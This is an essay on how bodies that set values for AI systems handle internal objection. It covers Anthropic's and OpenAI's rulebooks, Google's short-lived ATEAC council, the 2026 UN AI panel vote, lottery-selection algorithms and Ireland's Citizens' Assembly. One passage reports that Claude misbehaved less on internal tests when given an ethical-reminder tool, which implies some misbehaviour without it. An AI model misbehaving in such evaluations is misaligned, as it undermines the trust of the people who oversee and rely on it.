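# Why deliberative processes for AI values survive or break down under internal objection

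## The bodies that set values for AI, and four kinds of objection to them

The companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have to decide how those programs should behave, including which requests they refuse, whether they take sides in a political argument, and how they answer someone who hints at suicide. The companies' own employees have made most of these decisions. Companies, governments and researchers have also tried several ways of involving outsiders. They have found, as in politics, that a group broad enough to represent the public will include people or opinions that some of its members find unacceptable. Some groups work through the objection and finish the job, while others lose members, stall or close.

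A value-setting body is any group or procedure that produces guidance on how an AI system should behave. Its sponsor is the company, government or institute that sets it up and decides what to do with the result. There are three main kinds. A citizens' assembly consists of ordinary people who meet to hear evidence, discuss it and vote on recommendations. Organisers choose them by stratified lottery, a random draw adjusted until the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region. A multistakeholder council consists of experts or representatives of interest groups who meet to produce advice. The sponsor appoints the members, or the groups name them. In a collective constitution, members of the public propose statements and vote on them without having to meet, and the organisers assemble the successful statements into a written set of rules for a model.

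Real processes can combine these types. In 2022 Meta put nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups to discuss harassment on its virtual-reality platform. It held two more forums in 2023 and 2024, on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 participants. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by the political theorist Landemore, treats these forums as a preview of something larger. Participants talked to one another, as in an assembly, but Meta was collecting their considered opinions, so the forums were closer to an opinion poll with a discussion in the middle.

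### Who sets the values now

Anthropic and OpenAI, which make two of the strongest families of models, both write their own rules. Outsiders comment.

Anthropic calls its document a constitution and published the current version on 21 January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail who did what. Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, wrote most of the text. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections and led the revision of a draft from autumn 2025. Chris Olah drafted much of the material on the model's nature and psychology, and Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky gave feedback and helped to organise the project. Several Claude models commented on drafts and in many cases supplied the first wording. The acknowledgements also list more than thirty other employees and seventeen outsiders who gave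 feedback or discussed the text with the writers, among them the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, the philosopher Will MacAskill and a Catholic bishop, Paul Tighe. Landemore writes that a small internal team wrote the constitution with input from the model and "a handful of outside experts", which fits the company's own account, although "a handful" understates the number of outside commenters.

Anthropic treats Claude's constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave and uses it at several stages of training. Claude models also use it to generate training material, such as sample conversations and rankings of possible answers, which the company can use to train later models. The outcome of a dispute over one sentence in the constitution can therefore affect what tens of millions of users read.

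Since January, Anthropic has widened its consultations without giving anyone outside the company a vote. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026) describes talks with clergy, academics and other thinkers from over fifteen religious and cultural traditions, which the company hopes "might inform" its work, including the constitution. *Inviting hard questions* (2026) adds a survey of 52,000 Americans and another of 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries. The company promises to track and publicly report what it does about people's questions, though it remains free to answer no.

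OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a process in which any employee can comment or propose a change, dozens have written text, and a broad set of people from different departments approves the final version. The public contributes through feedback forms, published criticism and occasional organised exercises. The company reports, as a "pleasant surprise", that real consensus is often possible once people write down the trade-offs precisely enough to make a disagreement concrete. This is useful testimony about how to handle objections, but it comes from colleagues who share an employer and a deadline, so it may not apply to strangers.

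The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, reorganises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The division of labour has stayed the same. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it: OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, software developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is now asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck, and that Microsoft published its own AI rulebook in September.

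Anthropic names lead authors for Claude's constitution, while OpenAI describes a procedure for its Model Spec with dozens of contributors and no lead author. Someone who dislikes a passage in the Model Spec can therefore blame only the company, not particular people.

### What people object to

Objections to a value-setting body, or to a company team doing the same work, have four possible targets:

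- A member. In 2019 Google employees petitioned against one person whom the company had appointed to its new AI ethics council.
- A view. A participant is content to sit with everyone in the room but will not accept a rule that lets a model write sexually explicit stories.
- A decision, or the rule that produced it. A member on the losing side of a 51 to 49 vote argues that so thin a majority should not settle the matter.
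- The sponsor, or the mandate it gave. A critic holds that a private company has no business writing an AI's constitution, whomever it consults.

An observer can tell which kind of objection someone is making by imagining one change at a time and asking whether the person would still object. If replacing a member with someone who holds the same opinions would satisfy the objector, the objection is to the member. If the member could stay as long as the opinion went, the objection is to the view. Imagining the opposite vote result is even more revealing. Someone who complains about majority rule after losing 51 to 49, but would have kept quiet after winning by the same margin, is objecting to the decision rather than the rule. If none of these changes would help, the objection is probably to the sponsor.

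Complaints seldom fit just one of these kinds. *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026), published in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American news site, criticized the ethicists behind Claude's constitution. The headline presents an opinion in moral philosophy as a reason for concern about the people shaping the model, so the objection could be to the members or to the view. Anthropic could replace the ethicists and keep the text, or rewrite the text and keep the ethicists, and it is far from clear which would satisfy a reader persuaded by the article.

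Objections to the sponsor are even harder for a body to handle, because its members can do nothing to answer them. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay on the *California Law Review*'s website, credits Anthropic's constitution with genuine philosophical engagement but argues that this is beside the point, because voluntary principles last only until they become inconvenient. It cites OpenAI, which insisted for two years that advertising was incompatible with trustworthy AI, then announced personalised advertisements in January 2026. Nossel, the author of *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, sits on the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post. She finds the constitution both earnest and alarming, and calls for the remedies in her title. Consulting 170 outsiders instead of seventeen would not have answered either objection,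 because neither is about who was consulted.

Landemore offers one reply to this. She dislikes rules that a few companies write alone, and she would like public deliberation to end in a global citizens' assembly. But she thinks the companies are, for now, among the few organisations able to put the same question to hundreds of millions of people in the same week, and that no government is moving fast enough to do it alone, so a flawed sponsor may be the only one available. She also points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion without voiding the documents. This argument works only if someone can make the correction later, and the two critics doubt that anyone can when the sponsor may rewrite the text at will.

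### Three tests of survival

A body can "survive" an objection in three separate senses: it keeps meeting, it produces an output, or someone uses that output.

The first test depends on the kind of body. Most citizens' assemblies have a set end date, so an assembly passes if it completes its programme with most of its members still taking part. A standing council passes if it keeps meeting. Participants in a collective constitution never meet, so the process passes if enough people keep proposing and voting until the organisers close it. An output is a text that the body can call its own, such as a list of recommendations or a set of rules. Use is the strictest of the three tests, because it requires the sponsor to change a rule, a training run or a product as a result of what the body produced. Thanking the participants or publishing their report does not count.

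A body can pass the first two tests and fail the third. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had about 1,000 Americans draft a constitution and trained a separate model on it, but Anthropic kept using the constitution curated by its employees for Claude. OpenAI's programme of the same year, Democratic Inputs to AI, is a less clear case. The company picked ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them to prototype ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised the programme and wanted it to be bigger, judges that its scale never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. OpenAI counts "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs" among the sources of changes to the Model Spec, but doesn't credit any particular change to the ten teams. On the public evidence, the programme clearly produced something, but its effect on any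 model is hard to find, and that didn't require anyone to walk out.

A developer can also adopt only some of a process's results, and the best-documented example is OpenAI's next attempt. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person reviewed between five and twenty prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four candidate answers to each prompt and explained the ranking. The researchers then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People and model agreed about 80% of the time, and their disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This figure may slightly overstate the agreement between people and the Spec, because the ranking model had earlier been trained on human preference data, which OpenAI concedes probably affected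 its reading of the rules. The researchers drew up proposed changes to the Spec from the disagreements, some by hand and some with an automated procedure, and took them to internal review. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. It had said in advance that it was less likely to accept changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy.

It is fair to argue that the company should choose in this way, because participants judged single answers in isolation, and a permissive rule that looks harmless in one conversation might allow political manipulation across millions of them. But OpenAI never asked the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant, so the output was only indirectly theirs.

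This exercise had to survive very little objection. The participants did not meet, so nobody could refuse to sit with anyone else. They ranked answers and never voted on a rule, so there was no losing side. OpenAI concentrated on the preferences people shared and put off studying their disagreements, though it acknowledged that these show where no single default will satisfy everyone. A process built like this will almost always finish, because it gives participants no point at which to object. Anyone comparing survival rates has to allow for that.

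A group can also have its ideas used without having any power over the decision. Anthropic's talks with religious and philosophical groups have no decision rule and produce no joint text. Yet in one session, scholars of neuroscience and character formation described mentors as a kind of external conscience, which led the company to give Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a brief reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests when it had the tool, though Anthropic has yet to separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of pausing. Anthropic chose which idea to pursue, and the scholars had no control over the research.

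### How far the evidence reaches

There are few AI cases, most are less than four years old, and several were meant to be temporary experiments. Much of the evidence on how long such bodies hold together therefore comes from non-AI assemblies and councils, on topics such as climate, abortion or technical standards, where the sponsor is usually a government and the members' disputes are older.

Researchers have randomly assigned people, for instance to discussion groups of different make-up, and those experiments can show how discussion affects opinions. But no one has randomly assigned similar companies to have either a lottery-chosen assembly or an appointed council. If councils turn out to break up more often than assemblies, the cause might be that their members are appointed, or it might equally be that sponsors appoint councils for the questions that were already the most bitter.

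Reporting also distorts how often these bodies appear to fail. Suppose sponsors set up 20 councils, of which 4 collapse in public and 16 finish quietly. If journalists cover all 4 collapses and 2 of the quiet ones, a reader who counts the coverage sees 4 failures in 6, or 67%, when the true rate is 4 in 20, or 20%. The bias runs the other way for the third test, because journalists don't cover a report that a company shelves without comment, and companies wrote most of the accounts of their own consultations. Published cases probably overstate how often objections destroy a body and understate how often a body finishes its work and changes nothing.

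## Appointed councils: what happens when a member is found unacceptable

A company that appoints a council invites each member individually, then announces all the names together, usually with a line of praise for each. Readers take each name as a sign of whom the company respects. Anyone who objects to a member knows that the company made the choice and could reverse it, so they can petition the company. Members of a citizens' assembly attract fewer objections of this kind because a lottery picked them and nobody vouched for them.

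The risk of a campaign against at least one member rises quickly with the size of the council. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each appointee independently has a 10% chance of provoking an organised campaign. A council of eight then has a 57% chance of facing at least one (1 − 0.9^8), and a council of forty has a chance above 98%. A sponsor can lower the risk by choosing people who have never said anything controversial in public, but such people tend to make poor critics. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, was one of Google's appointees in 2019. She recalls in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that Google told them it had looked for people who would be forceful and say exactly what they thought.

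### Nine days at Google

Google created its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) partly because of earlier protests by its own employees, according to Kowitt (2019) in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*. Staff had objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone images with AI. Google said it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles.

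Kent Walker, then Google's senior vice president for global affairs, announced the council on 26 March 2019. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, named eight members:

- Alessandro Acquisti, an economist and privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa
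- De Kai, a researcher on language processing in Hong Kong
- Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of Trumbull, a company working on automation for energy and defence
- Joanna Bryson
- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state

The council's members were to meet four times in 2019, starting in April, to discuss problems such as facial recognition. Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. Members would speak as individuals, not for their institutions. Walker told the launch audience that the council would have no set agenda and could not veto projects, though he expected its reports to "help keep us honest", according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019). Some AI experts were already criticising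 the choice of James and Gibbens.

Acquisti withdrew on 30 March. He wrote on Twitter that he was devoted to research on fairness and inclusion in AI but did not believe the council was "the right forum" for that work. He named no other member in his statement and declined to say more, so any link between his withdrawal and James is a guess.

On 1 April a group of employees, Googlers Against Transphobia, published an open letter calling on the company to remove James. They called her views "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and cited several of her tweets, including one opposing the Equality Act, a bill to prohibit discrimination on the basis of sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) that 855 employees and 143 other people had signed by half past five that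 afternoon. The organisers later claimed more than 2,300 employees and more than 300 outsiders, while Common Dreams (2019), a progressive news site, put the number of employees at nearly 2,500. On either figure, almost nine in ten signatories were employees. Google's parent company had about 100,000 employees at the time, so roughly one in forty signed.

Critics also objected to Gibbens's business, which makes autonomous systems for the defence industry, because Google had only just given up a drone contract under pressure from its staff. Android Authority reported that when someone on Twitter raised James's record, Bryson replied that she knew worse about one of the other members.

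Bryson still stayed on the council. She describes herself as a liberal, and she told the Associated Press that political diversity on the panel made sense (O'Brien and Lerman, *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*). She thought that "bullying and shunning" solved nothing and that she could have tried to change James's mind face to face. Floridi's position was more awkward, because he backed the campaign against James and said that Google had misjudged what representation meant, yet remained a member. He hadn't known in advance who the other members would be. He wrote that resigning might become the only option later, but he was not convinced that it was right to resign "before even trying". *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council amid complaints* (The Register, 2019) reports both accounts.

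Google closed the council, ATEAC, late on 4 April. It said that, in the current environment, the council could not function as the company had wanted, and that Google would find "different ways of getting outside opinions".

### Who closed it, and why it was so easy

ATEAC never met, so it failed all three tests of survival, and its failure did not come from discussion among its members. One member had declined to take part and another had said publicly that they wanted a colleague removed, but at least two others were ready to attend and argue. Most of the pressure came from the sponsor's own employees.

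Those employees had good reason to expect that pressure would work, because they had already forced Google out of Maven, and 20,000 of them had walked out in late 2018 over its handling of sexual harassment. Google needs its engineers every day, but it needed the council only for four meetings and a summary, and it had not promised to follow any of the advice. When a sponsor alone decides who sits on a council, the influence of an objection depends on how much trouble the objector can cause the sponsor, and only indirectly on how many people share the objection or how good it is.

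The petitioners had asked Google to remove only James, but it dissolved the whole council and never explained why. A plausible reason is that either alternative would have hurt the company more. Keeping James meant a long fight with staff. Removing only her would have confirmed many conservatives' suspicion that Google was biased against them, at a time when its chief executive was meeting President Trump and discussing "political fairness". MIT Technology Review suggested that Google might have chosen James and Gibbens partly to appease critics on the right. If so, closing the council didn't help much. James (2019), in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, accused the company of giving in to "a rage mob" and asked how it could now expect conservatives to defend it against hostile policies from the left.

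Bryson had expected Google either to defend a difficult decision or to correct it, and was surprised when it did neither. The way Google had set up the board left it with little to defend. In *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, MIT Technology Review asked a dozen experts what had gone wrong, and several pointed to how the company had chosen the members. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University noted that Google had announced the board without explaining its criteria. Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity organisation Project Include, called it a huge mistake not to tell the members who their colleagues would be. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group, wanted a council with the authority to refuse projects, and a rule based on international human rights law that would exclude anyone with a record of discrimination.

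Criteria give the two sides something to argue about other than a person. Google had criteria, which Bryson lists as knowledge the company lacked, diversity across broad spectrums, readiness to criticise, and enough courtesy to listen and change one's mind. Had Google published the list in March, staff who objected to James would have had to show that she failed the last condition, or that the list should have included another, such as Gregory's. They might well have succeeded, but Google could then have removed her under a rule that applied to all eight members and kept the other six who were still willing to serve.

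Headlines also made the appointments more consequential by calling the council an ethics board. Bryson objects that it wasn't one, because Google had gathered people who knew things it didn't, and not all of them needed to be experts in ethics. Appointing someone to an ethics board implies much more approval of her ethics than appointing her to a panel of people whom Google would never hire. Google's announcement did little to clarify this distinction, since Walker introduced the council as a way of putting the company's "ethical charter" into practice.

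Google had planned for the council to spend a whole day, at least a quarter of its time, testing a draft policy on face recognition. Bryson believes that losing that day reduced the safety of the disadvantaged groups on whose behalf critics attacked the council. Her account of the agenda is the best available, but her estimate of the harm is harder to accept, because the council's advice would not have been binding and Google might have heard the same criticisms from the experts it continued to consult.

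### Should a council shut someone out for her views?

The employees' case began with what an appointment does to a person's standing. By giving James a seat, they wrote, Google "elevates and endorses her views, implying that hers is a valid perspective" (Business Insider quotes the letter). Choosing a member implies that her views are worth discussing, which weakens the common reply that a sponsor who wants diverse opinions endorses none of them in particular. Google had eight seats to fill and would not have given one to an astrologer for the sake of variety. It had already decided which disagreements were worth having on the council, and the staff were disputing that decision.

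Their second argument was about equality. An employee who helped draft the letter told MIT Technology Review that James "denies trans people exist", and that when AI fails, it fails for the same groups that Heritage's policies would harm. Some systems do misidentify transgender people. Suppose the council had discussed how a face-recognition program should classify them. A transgender member would first have had to persuade a colleague that the program could misclassify transgender people, while the other members could go straight to the policy. Seating that colleague therefore burdens the other members unequally, and the burden is heaviest for those with the most at stake. Bryson's hope of persuading James doesn't account for this burden, because she would not have been arguing about herself.

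If these arguments justify keeping people out, somebody has to set a limit, since almost every political opinion offends someone's idea of equality. Rawls (1997) offers one in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*. He calls citizens reasonable when they view one another as free and equal and are prepared to offer one another fair terms of cooperation. Reasonable citizens can still disagree about which idea of justice is best, and they can be devout, conservative or wrong. People fall outside the limit when they refuse to treat others as equals.

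It is unclear which side of this boundary James falls on. Her opposition to the Equality Act doesn't settle the question, because a person may think of transgender people as full equals and still believe that the bill would burden churches. A rule that excluded every opponent of the bill would also have excluded many members of Congress. James herself wrote of her "absolute unconditional acceptance of every member of the human family", and said that she had looked forward to being questioned about the apparent contradiction with her policies. Her critics thought that those policies, and remarks in which she called transgender women "biological males", showed that this acceptance meant little. Both sides could accept Rawls's definition and still disagree about her. Rawls was also writing about citizens who make laws together, whereas an advisory council makes none, so a company can decline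 to invite a reasonable person without wronging her.

The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), put more weight on how people argue. Their principle of reciprocity requires citizens to justify their demands with reasons that people who don't share their religious or philosophical beliefs could accept. When disagreement remains, each side should continue to respect the other's position if it meets the same standard. They regard abortion as a disagreement of this kind. The principle favours letting James sit on Google's council and judging the reasons she gives there, which became impossible once the company closed it. But James had been giving her reasons in public for years, and employees who had read them saw no need for a further trial to the detriment of their transgender colleagues. Reciprocity works best as a rule of conduct for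 existing members, because using it to decide who is admitted means relying on a public record that each side interprets differently.

In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000), the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe rejects the attempt to separate reasonable from unreasonable parties by reason alone. She argues that conflict and power are permanent and that any consensus leaves somebody out, so theorists who call the excluded party unreasonable are presenting a political victory as a philosophical finding. In her view, Rawls and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas misunderstand democracy's main task, which is to turn enemies, whom people want to destroy, into adversaries, whom people still fight but whose right to fight back they accept.

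This describes the Google affair well. James thought a mob was trying to silence her, and many of the staff thought she wanted to erase people they worked with. Mouffe's argument would support keeping James on the council only if James counted as an adversary, meaning someone who shares a commitment to liberty and equality but disagrees about what the words mean. The staff could reply that James had rejected equality itself, but they would then be drawing a boundary much like the one Rawls drew. On Mouffe's account, Google should have said that drawing this boundary was a political choice, and taken responsibility for it.

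Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University, one of the experts who commented on ATEAC, wanted to strengthen the antagonists of technology companies and do away with what she called "friendly in-house partnerships". Her view raises a doubt about whether a friendly council is the right place for such a fight, and suggests that the petition was the healthiest part of the episode.

The best argument against exclusion is that a body that shuts out a large part of the public cannot claim to speak for it, and the people shut out have no reason to accept its decisions. James made a version of this argument when she wrote that Heritage, like many businesses and nonprofits, relies on Google's search engine and YouTube to reach audiences, and that companies with so much control over what Americans read must treat a wide range of viewpoints fairly. Taking away her seat deprived conservatives of a voice,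 but ATEAC is a poor test of the argument because she was not their representative. Google told the members that none of them represented a particular class of people, and eight individuals with no constituents could not have spoken for the public with or without her.

The argument for admitting a member whom others find unacceptable becomes much stronger the more a body claims to act in the public's name, provided that members can't use their seats to remove anyone's equal protection. If a council writes the rules for a model that hundreds of millions of people use, and a third of a country can see that nobody who shares their views could ever sit on it, they will treat the rules as their opponents' rules. The sponsor of a small advisory panel can reasonably give more weight to standing, and refuse a seat to someone whose presence would drive out the people most affected.

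The employee who spoke to MIT Technology Review said that James was more than just a conservative voice, which suggests that Google's staff might have accepted a milder conservative. But a conservative who is acceptable to Google's staff may not be acceptable to conservatives. In a 2024 postscript, Bryson drew attention to what happened to James, whom much of her own side found too moderate within two years of the Google employees' objections. Conservatives and allies of Trump attacked her leadership of Heritage, and in 2021 the foundation replaced her with Kevin Roberts, who saw its role as "institutionalizing Trumpism".

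### Letting each group choose its own member

A sponsor can avoid vouching for individuals by choosing which interest groups get a seat and letting each group name its own member. If Google had done this, it might have given one seat each to conservative think tanks, civil rights organisations and its own employees. An employee who disliked the conservative nominee would have had to complain to the think tanks, which don't depend on Google's engineers and would probably have counted the complaint in her favour. Google could truthfully have said that it hadn't picked the nominee.

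People can still object to the list of groups, however. Staff could have asked why Heritage or its allies deserved a seat at all, and much of the anger in 2019 was about the foundation's positions on climate, immigration and gay rights as well as about James. The sponsor has the advantage of being able to defend a list by pointing to facts such as membership or the number of people affected, but every organisation left off the list now has a grievance, where before only a few individuals did.

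The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, has used a version of this method since 1919. Each member state sends four delegates, two representing the government, one representing employers and one representing workers. The organisation's constitution requires governments to choose the last two in agreement with the country's most representative organisations of each kind. Anyone can challenge a nomination, and the annual conference may refuse a delegate by a two-thirds vote, but only if the government broke the nomination rules. A delegate's opinions are not grounds for refusal, and the conference can decide whether the right organisation chose the delegate without judging the delegate's character.

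Group nomination also changes how members behave. James could have changed her mind on Google's council without embarrassing anyone, since she spoke only for herself. A nominee who compromises has to explain it to the group that nominated her, which can replace her. A council of nominees may therefore survive complaints about its members more easily but find it harder to agree on a text. If Heritage had nominated James, it would have kept the seat when she left, and her successor, Roberts, might have held it by the end of 2021.

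### The United Nations panel of 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which the UN General Assembly established by resolution in 2025, combines features of both methods. Its forty members write an annual assessment of existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, which is a narrower job than setting values. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres proposed forty of them on 4 February 2026, with a balance of regions and sexes. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists Russia, Iran and Israel among the nominees' countries, with two nominees each for Germany and the United States. Members serve in a personal capacity, as Google's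 did.

Eight days later the Assembly voted on the whole list of forty scientists. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records two different objections. The United States demanded a recorded vote and opposed the panel itself as "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Its representative named no individual, and choosing different members would not have satisfied her government. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said this person had close links with Russian institutions and helped to run a leading state-owned bank, which raised a possible conflict of interest.

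Neither objection stopped the appointments. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The 117 countries in favor made up 98% of those voting for or against, but only 61% of the Assembly's 193 members, because 72 countries did not vote. All forty appointees began three-year terms on the same day.

Objections from about 2,400 employees brought down Google's council in nine days, while the United States could not delay the Assembly's panel at all. The procedure explains much of the difference. At Google, a few executives decided, and they had to consider the consequences of an angry workforce. In the Assembly, the United States had one vote, and the other countries had no reason to give its objection more weight. The United States still has other ways to exert influence. Most of the leading models come from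 American companies, and the vote doesn't require those companies to show the panel anything.

Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not vote against one Russian nominee without also voting against 39 people to whom it had raised no objection, so it abstained and put its complaint on the record. Separate votes would have given Ukraine a fairer hearing on that nominee. They would also have let Russia and its friends retaliate by opposing another country's nominee, and with forty names and 193 governments there would have been many possible targets. The single vote protected the panel from this, but it also gave the Assembly no occasion to check the alleged conflict of interest. Such a charge can be checked against bank records and employment contracts, unlike a charge of being unreasonable in Rawls's sense. The British representative urged the new members to agree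 among themselves on how to manage their differences and to publish the procedure, which left them to deal with Ukraine's complaint after the Russian nominee had taken a seat.

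## Selection by lottery: what an objection to a member can and cannot change

Google's staff could petition executives, but someone who objects to a member of a citizens' assembly has no equivalent decision-maker to petition, because members are chosen at random. The organisers still make many other choices, and most arguments about assemblies are about those choices.

### From the invitation to the draw

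Organisers usually invite thousands of randomly chosen people. Those who accept form a pool, and a computer program draws the members from it. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that response rates are typically between 2 and 5%, and that graduates accept more readily than others. Organisers correct the imbalance with quotas, which set a minimum and maximum number of members with each trait, for example 19 to 21 women in an assembly of 40.

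Quotas make the volunteers' chances unequal. Suppose that 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for 20 seats, and the quotas require ten of each. A graduate has a 12.5% chance of being selected (10 in 80), and a non-graduate has a 50% chance (10 in 20). No lottery can close that gap without breaking the quotas. But when the quotas cover several traits, many lotteries can satisfy them, and some give the volunteers far more equal chances than others.

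Suppose fourteen people volunteer for two seats: six women with degrees, six men without, one woman without a degree (Ana) and one man with a degree (Ben). The quotas require one woman and one man, one with a degree and one without. Any of the six women with degrees can sit with any of the six men without, which makes 36 possible pairs. Ana and Ben can sit only with each other, which adds one more pair.

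An organiser could draw two names at random and redraw until the pair fits the quotas. All 37 pairs that fit would be equally likely, so Ana and Ben would each have a 1 in 37 chance (2.7%), and everyone else would have a 6 in 37 chance (16.2%). The organiser could instead match each woman graduate with a different man, add Ana and Ben as a seventh pair, and draw one of the seven pairs. Everyone would then have a 1 in 7 chance (14.3%).

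LEXIMIN, the algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues designed, makes the lottery more equal by raising the lowest chance of selection in the pool as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. A real pool allows far too many valid assemblies to list, so the program starts with a few, calculates the fairest probabilities for them, and adds whichever assembly would improve the result most. It repeats this until no addition would help, then draws one assembly using the final probabilities.

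Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with an older program on ten real pools. In the largest, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4%. The older program gave at least one of them a chance of 0.03% or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%. The people the older program almost never picked had many traits that were over-represented in the pool. They had good reason to object but no easy way of learning their odds. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers made the odds visible by turning LEXIMIN's result into 1,000 equally likely assemblies, numbered 000 to 999. They drew the three digits from lottery machines during a live broadcast, and each volunteer could look up how many of the 1,000 assemblies included them.

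Equalising chances can restrict who serves with whom. In the seven pairs, for example, each woman graduate can serve with only one of the six men. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, object that LEXIMIN and similar programs spread the draw over few assemblies, which can tie some volunteers' chances tightly together. Their main alternative gives every valid assembly the same chance, as redrawing until the quotas fit does, but is much faster. They found it simple to explain to practitioners and politicians, and it leaves the organisers no discretion once they have set the quotas. However, Ana and Ben would be back to 1 in 37. Another version keeps the more equal chances and makes the draw as random as they allow. Ana and Ben would keep their 1 in 7, and the other 36 pairs would share the rest evenly.

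None of these programs can detect whether volunteers lie about their traits. In the pool of 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates, a graduate who claimed to have no degree would raise her chance of selection from 12.5% to 48% (10 in 21). A program can reduce the reward for lying by holding down the highest chance anyone gets, but this often leaves many people with no chance, according to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024).

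### What the draw does to an objection

The organisers didn't know which members of the public the lottery would select, so a seat isn't an endorsement of the kind that Google's employees saw in James's appointment.

Replacing a member whom others object to wouldn't achieve much. Suppose that one adult in ten holds a view that other members find unacceptable. An assembly of 99 will include about ten people who hold it, and any replacement the organisers draw has roughly a one in ten chance of holding it too. Even if only one person in 100 holds the view, there is a 63% chance that at least one member will (1 − 0.99^99). To exclude it, the organisers would have to question every volunteer and reject those who held it. The assembly would then represent only the people the organisers approve of, and everyone else could treat its recommendations as the work of a hand-picked council.

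Choosing members by lottery does not answer the employees' argument about equality, because a transgender member carries the same extra burden whether an executive or a computer picked the colleague who needs persuading. Such encounters may even be more common in assemblies, because the organisers can't screen for them. The organisers can still set rules for how members treat each other.

### Grounds for removing a member

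Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 published unusually full rules. Its 99 ordinary members and chair considered subjects including abortion, climate change and how the country holds referendums. According to its *Selection of Members*, recruiters asked all candidates whether they were, had been or intended to be advocates for a group campaigning on any of these subjects. The recruiters' company asked again in a follow-up interview and excluded anyone who said yes, on the grounds that campaign groups could make written submissions instead. People who had only expressed an opinion could serve, though the chair asked members not to comment publicly on a subject while the assembly was considering it.

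A Scottish Parliament briefing describes a similar division of roles, in which assemblies don't recruit representatives of interest groups as members but may invite them to give expert evidence or help oversee the process. Under the Irish rule, James would probably have been ineligible for an assembly on transgender rights because of her job at Heritage. The head of a campaign for those rights would probably have been ineligible too, so the recruiters would not have needed to decide which of them was reasonable.

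Conduct is a vaguer ground for objection. The Citizens' Assembly makes its chair responsible for orderly conduct, and its principles entitle members to speak "without fear of personal attacks or criticism". The list of principles gives no penalty for breaking them, so much depends on the chair's judgement.

Early in 2018 the Citizens' Assembly excluded seven members because of how they had been recruited, not because of their opinions or behaviour. The seven had joined for the weekend of 13 and 14 January, on referendums, as replacements for people who had withdrawn. RED C, the polling company that recruited the members, was supposed to find them by knocking on doors in randomly chosen districts. In a random check, the assembly's staff discovered that one recruiter had found these seven through friends and family and phoned them. RED C then audited all its recruitment for the assembly and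 concluded that this was an isolated case. The assembly published the audit and told the seven that they could take no further part.

Their votes were a harder problem, because the assembly decided questions by a majority of the members voting, and seven doubtful votes mattered only where the result was close. The chair, Mary Laffoy, announced that nobody could now determine the majority view on four questions. On one of them, 52% had favoured a particular voting system for referendums with more than two options. If 75 members had voted, the count would have been 39 to 36, and removing seven of the 39 would have reversed the result. Laffoy promised that the assembly's report would give parliament full details of the fault.

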